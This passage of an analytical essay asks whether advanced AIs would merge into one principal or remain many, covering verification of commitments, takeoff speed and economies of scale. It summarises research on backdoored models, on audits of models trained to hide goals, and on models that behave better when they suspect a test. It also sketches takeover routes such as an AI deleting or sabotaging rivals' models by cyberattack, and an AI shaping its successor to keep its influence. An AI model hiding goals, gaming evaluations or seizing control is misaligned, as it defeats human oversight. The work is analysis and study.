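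Their theorem assumes that a device can withhold information but can't give false information, and they say that current systems lack these abilities. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a cruder device. Copies of the two parties meet inside a sealed computer and examine each other for several hours. The computer gives each side one word of advice, such as whether to sign, and erases everything else. This protects secrets if both sides trust the computer, but it doesn't help the copies understand what they are looking at.

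### Other ways to make a promise credible

Leskelä surveyed the mechanisms that advanced AIs might use to make binding commitments to one another, and found a serious weakness in each.

| Approach | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | Agents rebuild themselves so that others can follow how they decide | Current training methods produce tangled, opaque systems |
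| Central arbitrator | The agents jointly build a far more capable system that judges whether each one is sincere | It would be expensive and might still fail to understand them |
| Chains of trust | A and C can't read each other but make a deal through B, whom both can check | The links depend on accidents of history and design |
| Automatic mechanisms | A simple device acts when a visible trigger occurs | It can't represent complicated deals and may misfire in unforeseen conditions |
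| Delegation | An agent appoints a representative whose incentives favour keeping the deal | The representative may be as hard to read as the agent |
| Reputation | Agents keep promises because they want future deals | It fails when the stakes are high enough to end future dealings |

Reputation supports much of human cooperation, but it is nearly useless for a merger. An agent that can seize everything by cheating no longer needs anyone's trust. A long record of honest trade is also weak evidence of how a partner will behave at the handover, since an agent planning to cheat once, for the largest prize, would behave honestly until then.

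Leskelä expects that AIs' ability to commit to one another will vary from pair to pair, depending on similarities of design, shared history and even location. If so, mergers would probably begin among closely related AIs, such as those from the same developer. This might produce a few large blocs whose members understand one another much better than they understand outsiders. The blocs could then join through chains of trust or remain separate for a long time.

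She also thinks verification works better for promises than for threats. An AI that wants to prove it will carry out a threat may need its victim to take part in an expensive inspection, which the victim can decline. Crude automatic devices are the exception, since anyone can see what they will do.

### What reading the code can't settle

Critics sometimes cite Rice's theorem as proof that AIs can't verify one another. According to the theorem, no general method can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. This is because, for any program X, we can write a new program that runs X and then cooperates. The new program cooperates only if X eventually stops, so a general method for predicting cooperation would also determine whether any program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method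 can do that.

But an AI only needs a method that works on its partner, which may have deliberately made itself easy to understand, rather than one that works on every program. A careful inspector can also reject any partner it can't verify, as the proof-seeking programs do. And Rice's theorem doesn't apply to one pass through a neural network, which always stops after a fixed number of steps. In principle, one could learn everything about its behaviour by trying every input, but a model that reads 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4,699 possible inputs, which is too many to try. The obstacle is the size and disorder of the system, and no theorem proves that this obstacle will last.

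Paulson, a sceptic about coordination between AIs, illustrated this practical objection by comparing AIs that read each other's source code to humans who try to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. The comparison slightly understates what AIs could learn about each other, because a brain scan is blurred, whereas a copy of a neural network is exact and its owner can run it a million times in any situation. But having an exact copy of a network doesn't guarantee understanding it. Leskelä gives the example of the nematode *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Scientists have mapped all the connections between them and still can't explain most of what the worm does.

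Dai replied to Paulson that AIs will probably end up with explicit goals as they improve themselves, because explicit goals are harder for others to manipulate and make coordination easier. Leskelä describes a similar path, in which early AIs are poor at making commitments and their successors rebuild themselves to be readable. If so, merging would come late, after a period in which many opaque AIs had to rely on trade and treaties.

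A partner may also hide something on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for judging loan applications. The company can plant a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get a bad application approved by slightly changing a few details. One of their constructions works with any model. Unless inspectors who can only submit inputs can break a digital signature, they will never find an input on which the altered model and a clean model differ. Another construction is undetectable even to inspectors who have all the parameters and the training data, given standard cryptographic assumptions. It covers only certain simple kinds of network, and nobody has proved the same for large language models.

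Two AIs could defend against the second construction, in which the dishonest trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training. If A and B generated those numbers together and each repeated the training, this attack would fail. But repeating the training would be difficult. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, observes that ordinary software has a dependable link between the source code people read and the program computers run, and that language models lack this link. Reconstructing a model requires all of its code, data, parameters, training settings, software tools and hardware configuration.

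### Audits and tests of trained models

The most direct evidence about whether inspectors can discover a network's goal comes from games in which one team plants a goal and others look for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in training, even by exploiting the graders' mistakes. For example, the model learned that graders supposedly gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. They also trained the model not to reveal what it was doing. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three found it. The team that failed could talk to the model but had no access to its parameters or training data.

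Human auditors are slow, so Anthropic gave the same task to an AI investigator. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that the investigator found the planted goal in 13% of its attempts, and that the rate rose to 42% when a second AI pooled the findings of many investigations.

How much such an audit would help an AI considering a merger depends on how often it catches hidden goals. Suppose A is 80% sure that B is honest, and that the audit never flags an honest agent. If the audit catches three quarters of hidden goals and finds nothing, A can be 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25), or about 94%, sure. That would be enough for a merger that needs p to be at least 0.91. If the audit catches only 13%, a clean result raises A's confidence to just 82%. The figures from these games may overstate how well audits work, because the hidden goal showed up often in ordinary behaviour.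 Auditors would have much less to find in an AI that meant to cheat only after a handover.

Such an AI could also behave well whenever it suspected it was being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) examined whether models could tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. Models have improved greatly since, and there is no reason to think this skill has lagged behind.

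Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert misbehaviour, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also remarked more often that it might be facing a test, and the researchers found that such remarks made it behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the model suspected it was being tested.

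Paulson suspected that AIs would struggle to build simulations realistic enough to test other AIs, for the same reasons humans do. But auditors have one lasting advantage because they can examine a copy of the network from the inside. Three of the four human teams succeeded with help from this kind of access. If an AI refused to give its partners the same access, they would have some reason to suspect its goals.

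### Proving which model is running

Progress has been faster on showing what a computer is doing. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a May 2026 workshop where over 100 researchers and engineers discussed the problem. One option is confidential computing, in which a chip issues a signed statement that it has loaded the expected model and that nobody has tampered with the code. The recipient has to trust the chip's manufacturer. These systems also offer limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access, and they can't yet handle the largest models well.

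A zero-knowledge proof uses cryptography to show that a particular model produced a particular output, without revealing the model or requiring trust in the chip. These proofs take a lot of computation. Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* (2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which takes seconds or less without the proof. The workshop report describes rapid progress over the past two years and calls real-time proofs for leading models increasingly plausible in the coming years. Another method, which needs less computation, is to repeat some of the work elsewhere and compare the outputs, but small differences in the order of arithmetic can make the outputs disagree even when nobody has cheated.

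These methods tie an output to a set of parameters. They can show that B is running the same model today that A audited last week. This matters because an audit is worthless if B can swap models afterwards. The methods don't reveal what goal the parameters encode. They also don't show that B has no other computers, which is much harder to prove. One proposal at the workshop was for chips to prove that they have erased their memory. This could show that a known machine no longer holds an old AI, but it wouldn't detect a copy on an unknown machine.

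Governments face much the same problem when they want to limit one another's AI projects. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody could verify compliance with rules about computation in data centres today, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can spread training across many small sites. They propose, among other things, a data centre whose hardware and software both sides have checked, where either side can run computations without exposing its secrets. Such a data centre would be well suited to secure joint construction, but it would probably be used for treaties first, because a treaty about computation doesn't require anyone to read a network's goals.

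### Proofs about software

Mathematical proofs about ordinary software now take far less work to produce. Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries in a project with Theorem. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs first. One proof shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such work used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

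Some of the older scepticism about programs proving things about each other was based on how much work the proofs required, and these results weaken that objection considerably. AIs could soon have proofs that the software that holds a deposit, counts votes or supervises a handover does exactly what its specification requires. Even then, they would have to trust the program that checks the proofs. Tristan Stérin used Claude to look for bugs in proof checkers and found seven ways to make Rocq, a widely used one, accept a false theorem. Its developers fixed the bugs, and independent checkers written by different people make such errors less dangerous.

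Proving that a network has a particular goal requires first defining exactly what having that goal means. Memory errors have an exact definition, but nobody has exactly defined "pursues the agreed compromise" for a system that will meet situations its builders never imagined. Verifying the code would not be enough either. The code that runs a language model is fairly short and mostly multiplies large tables of numbers. A proof that this code never crashes would hold equally for a model that keeps its bargains and one that breaks them, because the two differ only in those numbers.

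If the successor had a separate, explicit utility function, as Dai imagined, A and B could at least prove that its code used the function they had agreed on. They would still have to show that the rest of the system, including the learned parts that predict the consequences of its actions, correctly applied that function.

### Observations that should move each side

People who expect many separate agents should become less confident if auditors reliably find planted goals in models built to hide them. The test would have to be harder than the ones so far. Whoever hides the goal should know the auditors' methods, the goal should stay dormant until a rare opportunity arises, and the auditors should have the model's parameters but no honest account of its training. A success rate above 95%, with few false accusations, would make many mergers feasible. The evidence would be stronger if the rate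 held up as both sides became more capable.

If a leading AI kept its goals in a separate, readable part of its design and could still compete with rivals whose goals can't be read, that would be even stronger evidence that AI agents can verify one another's goals. It would also be stronger evidence if two governments or companies that distrust each other trained a model together, each could reproduce the result, and both then gave the model real authority.

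Mergers would seem less likely if models that passed demanding audits later turned out to have had hidden goals, or if more capable models became harder to audit even as the auditors improved. They would seem much less likely if someone extended the proofs about undetectable backdoors to large language models, especially if the result held even when both parties supplied the random numbers and watched the training.

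Progress in proving which model is running is harder to interpret. If agents could easily prove this but audits of their goals did not improve, the proofs would help them make treaties more than merge. Staying separate would then become more valuable, and we should expect a growing number of enforceable agreements between separate agents.

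## How fast the leading systems pull ahead

Checking a partner takes time, and a strong agent will bother only if the partner could help or hurt it. Both the time available and the balance of strength among agents depend on the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. An agent that comes out of that period far ahead of the others may never need a partner, while several agents that come out close together have to fight, trade or merge.

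### Speed and the size of the gap

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI gets through this period, though forecasters choose different start and end points. Tom Davidson, for example, once predicted that AIs would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AIs would follow within another year. The blog Astral Codex Ten used this forecast to argue that progress can be gradual and still frighteningly fast.

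The gap between the leader and its followers matters more to a possible merger than the speed of takeoff. A fast takeoff may not put anyone far ahead, because everyone may speed up together. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder take over the world. The holder would not yet be a singleton, and might be too cautious or too ethical to become one.

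If capability doubles at a steady rate, and the follower is on the same path some time behind, then

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If capability doubles yearly, a system with a three-month lead is 2^(3/12), or about 1.2, times as capable as the one behind it. If capability doubles monthly, the same lead makes it 2^3, or 8, times as capable.

| Capability doubles every | One-month lead | Three-month lead | One-year lead |
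|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.12 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 3 months | 1.26 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |

The table greatly simplifies capability by treating it as a single number. An AI that is eight times better at research may not be eight times better at winning a war. Still, a three-month lead that is a minor commercial advantage when progress is slow can be overwhelming when progress is fast.

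### How speed changes the bargain

A fast takeoff can leave one agent so far ahead that it has nobody to merge with. In a slow takeoff, rivals are more likely to stay close in capability, so each has something to fear from the others and might choose to merge. But a slow takeoff also allows more time to build alternatives to merger, such as courts, inspectorates and treaties, which take years. Harack, Trager and colleagues thought it would take about five years of serious effort to make rules about computation in data centres verifiable. A one-year takeoff would be over before such a system worked, while in a ten-year takeoff AIs might already be subject to it and so have less to gain by merging.

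Agents that expect the balance of power to shift will disagree about when to make a deal. Suppose two sides could fight over a prize worth 100 points. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined capability, and each loses 10 points by fighting. The leader stays three months ahead. While capability doubles yearly, the leader has about a 54% chance of winning and the follower 46%. Once capability doubles monthly, the chances are 89% and 11%. The follower's expected gain from war falls from about 36 points to 1, so it wants a deal before that happens. The leader would rather wait, because it will soon be able to dictate terms.

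Waiting is safe for the leader only if the follower won't attack first. A war today is worth 46 − 10 = 36 points to the follower, far more than it can expect later, and 54 − 10 = 44 points to the leader. If the leader takes the threat of attack seriously, it should therefore prefer a successor that gives the follower 36 points and keeps 64 for the leader's goals. If the follower can't attack, or the leader doesn't notice the danger, the leader will wait.

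Better inspection tools might eventually make the follower sure enough of the leader to pass the threshold for merging, but its position weakens every month it waits for them. It may have to choose between merging with a partner it hasn't properly checked and settling for a much smaller share later. Agreement might be easiest before anyone knows who will pull ahead, when a merger insures each side against falling behind. Both sides have to be unsure, though, because two agents that each expect to win will both want to wait.

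### The dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued for weeks on their shared blog about whether a single AI project could overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, because an AI that improved its own design would use the improved design to find the next improvement. He compared this to a nuclear pile, in which the reaction dies down if each splitting atom sets off slightly less than one more on average, and runs away if the average is slightly more than one. A small improvement could therefore make an enormous difference, just as fairly modest changes to an ape's brain had produced a species that dominated the planet. The first project to pass the threshold might be too far ahead to catch by the time the second reached it.

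Hanson thought that intelligence consisted mostly of a vast number of skills and pieces of knowledge, which many groups would develop, sell and copy. No single insight would be worth more than everything else in the economy. The first farmers and the first industrial nations grew much faster than their neighbours, but their methods spread, and none of them came to rule the world. Hanson thought the world economy, which then doubled in about 15 years, might come to double every month or less, but unlike Yudkowsky, he didn't expect that growth to happen in one place.

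Some later developments favour Hanson. Yudkowsky's early theory assumed that a self-improving AI could double its abilities in seconds to hours, because it would think at about the speed of a processor's clock. Millidge points out in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) that today's AIs think millions of times slower, producing at most a few thousand words or word fragments a second, and that training a successor commonly takes three to six months. A leader with a three-month head start would barely finish one training cycle before its rivals began theirs.

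The cycle could shorten if AIs learned new skills continuously, as people do, without anyone training a new network. It could also shorten if they improved the ordinary software around the network, which takes much less time than retraining. The rise of large general-purpose networks gives some support to Yudkowsky, because a company that improves one network can improve its abilities in many fields at once. This fits less well with Hanson's picture of separately developed skills.

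### Whether a gradual takeoff can produce a winner

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted most of Hanson's side of the argument. Following the AI researcher Paul Christiano, he assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with progress spread among many projects. He still put the chance that one project or AI could take over the world at 30% or more.

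His evidence came from military history. He guessed that the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have had about a 90% chance of beating the whole world. If a lead of about 30 years was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when everything moves 10 to 100 times faster. A project could get that far ahead without making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined, because it could use everyone's published discoveries plus its own secret ones. Spies might not close the gap either. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first atomic bomb four years after the Americans did.

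Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his argument had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The wind in his next example represents discoveries that everyone can use. If a strong wind provides 90% of the acceleration and blows on both cars equally, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

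The ratio in the table jumps from 1.2 to 8 only if the follower speeds up three months after the leader, as it would if each project's own AIs caused the acceleration. If published discoveries speed up both projects on the same day, the ratio stays at 1.2, but the three-month lead shrinks to about a week because the follower can now cover the same ground much faster.

After the correction, Kokotajlo thought a decisive lead was unlikely if progress was widely distributed. But he still thought one company would probably get such a lead if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The 30% is a guess, and nobody has a model that would confirm it. But it suggests we should try to measure how much of the leader's progress comes from ideas its rivals don't have.

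Leading companies try to keep such ideas secret. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying the pace of research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Keeping secrets from spies may be harder. In a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said that security staff at AI companies had told him they assumed Chinese intelligence was probably already inside their systems and could take what it really wanted.

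### Turning a lead into control

In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge considers takeoff from the point of view of an AI that wants to become a singleton. To succeed through self-improvement, the AI must double its capability in much less time than its lead over its rivals, then turn its intelligence into power before they catch up. If it fails, the result is what he calls "AI polytheism", with anything from a handful of rivals to an almost unlimited population.

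That window of a few months rules out some methods. Elections come every few years, and earning enough money to outbid every competitor for chips would probably take too long. A cyberattack would be faster. The leader could break into rival companies and delete their models, or introduce subtle bugs that spoil their training. Success would depend on how well the defenders' own AIs protected them. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a set of wiki notes, attributes to Christiano the similar view that the runners-up will have AI almost as capable as the leader's, so they can fight back fairly effectively.

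A leader might also win without any single decisive moment, because a larger economy can invest more and so grow faster. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, an early lead over the computer grows in this way. But Millidge observes that when people play each other, the weaker players notice the growing lead and unite against the leader. The players usually end up in two blocs of nearly equal strength. An AI could therefore be stronger than any one rival for a long time and still be unable to beat them together.

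In 2019, Kokotajlo doubted that coalitions would work because he thought AI progress depended on rare, gifted people talking face to face, which is harder to share than goods. That reason has weakened now that AIs do more of the research, since companies can copy AIs. He also argued that a successful coalition is itself a project that could gain a decisive advantage. If its members pooled their models, chips and research to catch the leader, they would already have done much of what a merger requires, and a shared successor would prevent them from turning on one another afterwards. The followers in a moderately close race may therefore have the strongest reason to merge. That could leave two blocs, and Dai feared that merging might stall at that number.

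Millidge concludes that the conditions for a singleton are quite restrictive and that a fairly stable oligopoly is more likely, though he calls confident predictions foolhardy. He adds that one AI could later end up with almost everything, even if its rivals survived on Earth, by stopping them from launching probes to distant galaxies, where colonies would be very hard to conquer once established. It might have to keep up this blockade for thousands or even millions of years.

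He concludes that racing can be good because a smaller gap between the leader and the followers gives the winner less time to take over, an uncomfortable conclusion for people who fear a singleton. This holds only when the followers race, because the leader widens the gap by racing.

### Self-improvement and what slows it

How fast the leading systems pull ahead depends on how quickly AI improves once AIs do most of the research. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, start with effective compute, which is the available computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms need about a third as much computation to do the same job. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 a year, which they round down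 to ten. At that rate it doubles every 3.6 months, and a three-month lead means having about 1.8 times as much effective compute.

Capability may grow much more slowly than effective compute. If each new step in ability needs ten times as much computation as the last, exponential growth in compute produces only steady progress. But if AIs speed up research, and that research produces more and faster AIs, growth could become hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises with the level reached. Mathematically, hyperbolic growth becomes infinite on a fixed date.

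Suppose capability is proportional to 1 divided by the number of months left before that date, and that the follower stays three months behind. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's then grows faster and faster as the leader nears the date. When the leader has 15 months left, the follower has 18, and the ratio is 18/15 = 1.2. When the leader has one month left, the follower has four, and the ratio is 4.

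Genewein and colleagues expect friction to slow growth long before it becomes infinite, making the curve S-shaped. Projects might run out of good training data, although AIs may be able to generate more from their own experience. More advanced AIs might need far more computation to run, and some tasks might still require people, who would become the bottleneck. Nobody knows when such limits would start to slow progress. The timing matters a great deal for mergers, because on an S-shaped path the follower nearly catches up once the leader reaches the flat part. The leader's advantage would then be large but temporary, and the leader would have to use it or bargain before it faded.

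Forethought has modeled whether software progress alone could drive an intelligence explosion while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. The answer depends on r, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) estimates r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. In a simple version of the model, AIs do all the research, so every doubling of efficiency also doubles the research workforce. If r is 2, each doubling then takes about 71% as long as the one before. If the first takes four months, all the later doublings, until progress hits some limit, take less than ten months in total. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress keeps slowing. The dividing line between speeding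 up and slowing down is r = 1, much like the critical point in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile analogy.

Estimates of r may be too high, because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a technique saves 10% in a small run but quadruples the efficiency of a run 100,000 times larger. Past estimates of progress included gains from such techniques that depended on growth in computing power, which would not be available in a software-only explosion. Davidson thinks the error is small, since companies probably compare new algorithms with fairly recent ones, but he is guessing about how they measure progress. He asks them to publish the figures that would settle the question.

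### Evidence from the leading companies

AI research has sped up, and AI is probably part of the reason. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

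The share of Anthropic's acceleration due to AI is disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting that extra computing power separately brings AI's share below 50%, by his account. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labour alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.46, while doubling both speeds it up by 2. If Tadepalli is right, a leader needs chips as well as clever AIs to pull away, and rivals can try to buy chips too, while governments can count them.

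Faster progress at one company is weak evidence of a widening gap unless we know how its rivals are doing. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. Anthropic may have been pulling ahead, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two other possible explanations from METR. The company's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the benchmarks than others are.

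OpenAI has sped up too, at least by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. Measured progress in what the models can do has not sped up as much. Two leading companies accelerating in the same year looks more like the effect of something that helps both, Kokotajlo's wind, than of something inside one company, although both might be making similar discoveries in secret.

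Outsiders can no longer judge a lead by the number of chips or the size of training runs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures and warned that they leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems by trial and error. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives his examples. Three successive Claude models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.

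Better algorithms can put a company far ahead without any visible new data centre if it keeps them secret. Once a follower learns of them, it can copy them at almost no cost and catch up without matching the leader's spending. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on common limits and not cross each one until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. If every developer kept to these limits, followers would also catch up each time the leader stopped at one, which would help to preserve plurality.

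### A company's lead and an AI's lead

All of this evidence is about companies. A company whose AIs follow its instructions could take over the world without any AI becoming a principal. The human owners would then hold the power, and no merger between AIs would be involved. For an AI to have a lead of its own, it must pursue its own goals and control enough computing power to act on them.

The number of leading AIs may not match the number of leading companies. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of up to three of their smartest AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything. Two of those minds in the same company could have different goals, and comparing companies would not reveal their rivalry.

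Theft shows most clearly how a company's lead differs from its AI's lead. If a rival steals the leading company's model, the company loses its lead at once, but the AI may gain because copies of it now run on both sides. If the AI's goals are impersonal, meaning that they don't depend on which copy achieves them, the two sets of copies could cooperate as one principal while their owners compete.

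An AI's lead may also be short, because its own developer is training a replacement that might have different goals. Even the most capable AI in the world would therefore be in the position of the weakening follower if it wanted to keep its influence. It would have months to shape its successor or make a deal with another AI. That gives it a reason to merge early, but potential partners would have reason to doubt that it will still control anything by the time the deal takes effect.

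### Signs of a widening or narrowing gap

The strongest evidence for a single winner would be a lead that keeps growing after AIs take over most AI research. Suppose the second-best developer needed three months to match the leader's best model, then five months a year later, then nine. If the lead grew like this while progress was also accelerating, it would mean that shared discoveries were no longer keeping developers close together. People who expect many lasting agents should then become much less confident, and so should people who expect a voluntary merger, because the leader would soon have no reason to offer one.

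If the followers' delay stayed the same or shrank through a year of automated research, Yudkowsky's original picture would look much less likely. The evidence against it would be especially strong if the delay shrank in proportion to the doubling time, because the ratio between leader and follower would then stay constant however fast both moved. Hanson and Millidge would have been right about the gap, and whether agents merge or remain many would depend on other things, such as verification.

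These comparisons have to include models that companies have not released. A leader that kept its best system for its own research could look level with its rivals while it pulled ahead. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research is done by AI and how the company allocates its computing power. If several developers reported the same measurements to independent inspectors, outsiders could see whether automation was helping the leader more than the rest.

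Direct estimates of r would also help. A value that stayed well above 1 while a company held its computing power fixed would support a software explosion, and a value that fell steadily towards 0.5 would count against one. Finally, if the followers began to pool research and chips against a leader, a lasting balance of power would become more likely, and so would a merger among the followers.

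## Whether one large mind outperforms many

Followers who pool their chips and research against a leader expect to achieve more together than they did apart. Whether they are right depends on returns to scale in cognition, meaning how much more a thinking system achieves per unit of resources as it grows. If doubling a system's computing power triples the number of problems it can solve, large agents will tend to outpace small ones. If it only doubles the number, a thousand small agents can match one large agent with the same total resources.

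The claim that "AI rewards size" can mean that bigger models think better, that more workers get more done, or that one principal does better than several. Only the last of these bears directly on mergers, though people often confuse the three.

There is good evidence that bigger models perform better. Genewein and colleagues describe performance improving predictably as developers add parameters, data and computing power. More workers also get more done, at least on some tasks. *AGIs as collectives* argues that even developers who train a single AGI will have strong reasons to copy it many times and let the copies share what they learn. But none of this shows that one principal does better than two, because two rivals could each own a huge model and run a million copies of it. To test that, we would have to hold the models, the number of workers and the computing power constant, and change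 only who owns the models and whose goals they serve.

### Why companies stop growing

Size is an advantage in many industries. A car factory costs nearly as much to design for a thousand cars as for a million, and a telephone network becomes more useful with each new subscriber. But companies eventually stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. Dai (2019) argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that AI would remove most of this cost. Dai attributed most coordination costs to conflicts of interest, which would disappear if all of a company's workers were AIs that shared the chief executive's goals.

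Shared goals also make it easier to set prices. Suppose a steelmaker with no competitors can make a tonne of steel for $50 and charges $80. A toolmaker who could get $70 of value from the steel doesn't buy it, so $20 of possible gain is lost. The steelmaker would sell to this customer for $69, but then every customer would claim the steel was worth only $69 to them. If one owner runs both businesses with copies of the same AI, the toolmaking copy has no reason to lie about what the steel is worth, and the steelmaking copy can supply it at cost.

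On this route to consolidation, a company that started with one AI, or with many AIs loyal to one person, could outgrow its rivals without AIs with different goals having to merge. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* suggests that it might be best for output if copies of one AGI controlled everything. Some countries might then nationalise their whole economies, put one AGI in charge, and outcompete countries that refused to. Bostrom made a similar point in *Superintelligence*, adding that an AI with perfectly loyal parts would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe.

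### A simple model of the best size

A small calculation shows how much coordination costs could matter. Suppose an organisation has n units of workers or computing power, and

output per unit = n^0.2 − c·n

The first term is the benefit of size, which grows by only about 15% each time n doubles. The second term is the output lost to coordination, which increases with c. Output per unit is greatest when n = (0.2/c)^1.25.

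| Coordination cost c | Best size | Output per unit at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 42 | 1.69 |
| 0.001 | about 750 | 3.01 |
| 0.0001 | about 13,400 | 5.35 |

An economy with 7,500 units of resources would have room for nearly 180 organisations of the best size when c is 0.01, but only ten when c is 0.001. When c is 0.0001, the best size is larger than the whole economy, so a single organisation would do best.

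The result depends on the benefit of size, because easier coordination lets organisations grow but doesn't give them a reason to. If size brings no benefit, we replace n^0.2 with 1, and output per unit becomes 1 − c·n. The smallest organisation is then the most efficient for any positive c, and all sizes do equally well if c is zero. A weaker benefit also makes the best size much smaller. With n^0.05 in place of n^0.2, cutting c from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the best size only from about 5 to about 61.

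AI does seem to offer an economy of scale. Teaching a model a skill costs about the same whether ten copies will use it or ten million. Genewein and colleagues note that identical copies can share even the raw signals they learn from, which is harder for different models. However, an owner can sell a skill to rivals, as companies sell software, so spreading the cost of learning it doesn't always require a single owner.

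The model also leaves out trade. Suppose many small owners cooperate by contract and get the same benefit of size, but bargaining and enforcing contracts adds a cost of t·n. At its best size, such a network produces (c/(c + t))^0.25 times as much per unit as a single owner, or about 84% as much if t equals c. If AI then cuts both c and t to a tenth, the figure stays at 84% because their ratio hasn't changed. If t alone falls to a tenth of c, it rises to about 98%.

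These percentages determine how sure an agent should be before it merges. If a cheated agent keeps nothing, and agents don't mind ceasing to be distinct, an agent that already gets 98% of its share of the merged output through trade should merge only if it is at least 98% sure that the merger is genuine. An agent that gets 84% needs to be only 84% sure. Dai's argument therefore gives one owner a strong advantage only if AI makes working together under one owner much easier relative to trading. Dai has a reason to expect this, since copies with the same goals can be honest with each other and rival traders often can't. But Krier predicts that AI agents will bargain with almost no effort, which would reduce the advantage of having one owner.

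### Can one owner copy a market?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who discussed the argument with Dai, found it compelling but doubted that different goals were the whole problem. In the large companies where he had worked, his goals hadn't conflicted with the company's, but the company's plan was too big and complicated for him to understand easily. AIs with identical goals might also need a lot of resources to tell one another everything they needed to know. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related argument against central planning in the 1940s. He said that knowledge of local conditions is scattered among the people on the spot, so they should make the decisions.

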